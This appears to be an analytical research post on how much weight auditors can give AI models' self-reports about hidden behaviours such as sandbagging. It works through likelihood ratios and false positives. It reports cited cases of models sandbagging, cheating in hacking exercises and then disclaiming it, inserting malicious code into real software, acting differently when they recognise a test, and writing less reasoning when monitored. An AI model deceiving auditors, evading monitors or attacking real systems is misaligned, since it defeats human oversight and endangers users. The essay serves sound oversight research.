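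Removing Gemma's refusal direction made its "no" answers more informative. At the same injection strength, the unaltered model detected 10.8% of injections with no false positives, so a "no" would lower an auditor's estimate of the chance of an injection from 50% to only 47%. With refusal removed, a "no" lowers it to 28%. Removing refusal also produced some false positives, so a "yes" may be weaker evidence than before.

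False positives are also a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. If a company screened 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which had a hidden behaviour, using a test with the altered Gemma's true and false positive rates, it would flag about 6 of the 10 and about 72 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be right.

### When zero isn't zero

The table gives Opus 4.1 a minimum ratio because a short run of controls with no false positives can't establish that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials is about 5%, so the true ratio could be as low as 7. It could also be 200, if the true rate is 0.1%. Lindsey's 100 control trials are too few to distinguish these two rates.

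To show that a test with a 20% detection rate has a ratio of at least 100, researchers would need to show that its false positive rate is no higher than 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 control trials with no false alarms. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report changes to its activations, and it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 control runs. Even that perfect score shows only that the ratio is at least about 30.

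### A hundred answers from one model

One answer is weak evidence, and collecting many can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten answers in a row claimed sandbagging, treating them as independent and multiplying by 2.1 for each would give a combined ratio of about 1,600 and raise a 10% suspicion to more than 99%.

The multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent once we know whether the model is sandbagging, and they aren't. They come from the same weights and the same adapter, often in reply to similar questions. If a harmless feature of a model triggers the sandbagging claim once, it will probably do so again.

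Denials have the same problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divided 500 concepts into two groups of nearly equal size according to how often Gemma detected them. Gemma detected an average of 66.1% of injections in one group and 8.8% in the other. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a single unknown concept has been injected, asks Gemma about it five times, and gets five denials. If the auditor treats the denials as independent and uses the average detection rate of about 37%, the probability falls to 9%. But Gemma would probably give five denials anyway if the concept is one it rarely detects. Accounting for the two groups, and assuming no false positives, the probability falls only to 24%.

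Benchmarks can look larger than they are for this reason. *WaXup* (2026) puts 50 questions to each of 56 AuditBench models, which makes at least 2,800 answers. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *n* answers from one model are worth:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same model. If it were 0.3, each model's 50 answers would be worth about three independent answers, and the whole benchmark about 180. Even that is an overestimate, because the 56 models share 14 behaviours.

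It is better to treat the whole set of answers as one observation and estimate what share of harmless models would produce a similar set. If half of all sandbaggers made the claim in a third of their answers, the likelihood ratio would be 10 if one in twenty harmless models did the same, but 1.5 if one in three did. The comparison models' average of 15.8% is consistent with either share, and the sandbaggers' 33.0% comes from only two models.

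Repetition helps remove random noise, which is why Shenoy and colleagues looked for recurring descriptions in the answers of the encrypted-attack models. However, if an adapter is biased towards a particular false report, that report will recur as well. A follow-up question to the same adapter has a similar weakness. If its yes-or-no answers about a named behaviour were right 90% of the time in both directions, each answer would have a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own, but an auditor couldn't multiply that by the ratio for the original report.

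### Behaviour that nobody implanted

Researchers usually implant behaviours that can be described in a sentence, and train them in with hundreds or thousands of examples. A tendency that arises by accident may be more diffuse, and the model may be unable to describe it. The detection rate for accidental tendencies could be higher or lower than for implanted ones, though lower seems more likely.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* provides some evidence on unplanned behaviour. In its hacking exercises, models had to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Nobody told them to cheat, but every model tried to at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the exercise. An automated monitor, checked against examples that people had identified, found the attempts in the transcripts.

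When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action but said the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The answer to "Did you cheat?" therefore depends partly on whether the model and the auditor mean the same thing by cheating. Asking about a specific act, such as whether the model searched for the answer online, would avoid some of that confusion.

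These results give something like a detection rate but no false positive rate. To calculate a likelihood ratio, AISI would also need to know how often models confess to cheating in runs where they followed the rules.

### Making a report worth more

An auditor can estimate both rates by putting the same questions to models whose behaviour is known. Some should have a behaviour like the suspected one. Others should have nothing to find but have gone through similar fine-tuning, because testing only the starting model can't show how often harmless fine-tuning triggers a report.

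An auditor also needs the false positive rate for the particular claim, since harmless models are likely to make some claims, such as that they are thorough, more often than others.

The prompt should stay the same too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested seven versions of the injection question on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. Three versions produced no false positives in either model. Two others, one that gave no background and one that described an injected thought as on the tip of the tongue, produced more false positives and fewer detections. Recasting the conversation as a story also led Gemma to report injections that hadn't happened, so rates measured with one format don't carry over to another.

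For reports about internal states, Ferrara proposes two further comparisons. The first is with a random disturbance that damages the model's output as much as the real intervention does, because a model might notice only that something is broken. The second is with a copy of the model that sees only the visible text. A report has to outperform this copy to show anything beyond what a reader could infer. Ferrara fully matched the damage in only one of the eight models, which shows how hard it is to build good controls.

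Halving the false positive rate doubles the ratio for a positive report. Raising a 60% detection rate can't double the ratio, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The separate adapters in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* roughly halved the rate of invented reports, but the tests mostly used models with a hidden behaviour, so the improvement on harmless models could be larger or smaller.

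The most useful follow-up is to test the claim against the model's behaviour. Suppose a behavioural test catches 80% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models (invented figures). A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the 19% suspicion from the first example to 79%. A negative result would lower it to about 5%. Multiplying the ratios is more reasonable here because the test and the adapter are less likely to fail for the same reason.

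Auditors also have to go by behaviour when a model gives the right answer and then acts against it. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software used by real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so an auditor who had only asked the question would have been reassured.

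Auditors may eventually be able to check a report by looking inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues found a similarity between choosing and reporting that an auditor could measure without understanding the report, but so far the evidence comes from a narrow task with artificial preferences. A lie detector is less promising. Cooney and colleagues conclude from their yes-or-no questions that self-reports often have error rates too high for real audits, and they add that the model with a hidden objective may be unable to introspect on it. If so, its denial isn't a lie, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it.

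### Training against confession

All these rates can change if somebody trains a model to deny what it does. Such training lowers the detection rate, and once that falls to the false positive rate, neither a "yes" nor a "no" gives the auditor any evidence. An auditor who suspects denial training should therefore give a denial almost no weight, however reliable denials are in ordinary models.

Denial training can also distort the comparison group, as it may have done for the 15.8% figure. If ordinary harmless models claimed to sandbag in 25% of their answers, the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.3, and such a claim would raise an auditor's suspicion from 10% to only 13%.

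Adapters can get past some denial training, but someone who controls a model's weights can defeat an adapter audit, as Merrill and zekem showed in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also answer differently because it recognises an audit. Few users ask a chatbot to list its hidden tendencies, so the question is a clue. Suppose a model with a bad habit admits it 30% of the time in ordinary conversation but 5% of the time when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 80% of audits. It then admits the habit in 10% of audits. If models without the habit falsely admit to it 5% of the time, an admission is only twice as likely from a model that has the habit, rather than six times. Asking again won't help much, because the suspicion is likely to affect every answer.

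Those figures are invented, but models commonly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports from this work that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test. Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model concluded it was being tested, and neither shows that it changed its answer.

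Anthropic's own measure comes closer to that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits. A judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those from Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed or by how much, which an auditor would need to know to correct a detection rate.

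*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar cases from real programming work, contrary to the expectation that models behave better in tests. The difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

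Models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value for comparing models.

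A model could misread a question about hidden behaviour in the same way. It might take the question as a test of honesty and confess, or as an attempt at manipulation and deny everything. An auditor could vary the apparent purpose of the question to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the auditor's single estimate of the detection rate is too simple, though a stable answer wouldn't prove that the model is honest.

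Checking a self-report against the model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A transcript of what a model did is still a useful check on what it reports, but if the model denies something, the absence of that thing from its written reasoning can't confirm the denial.
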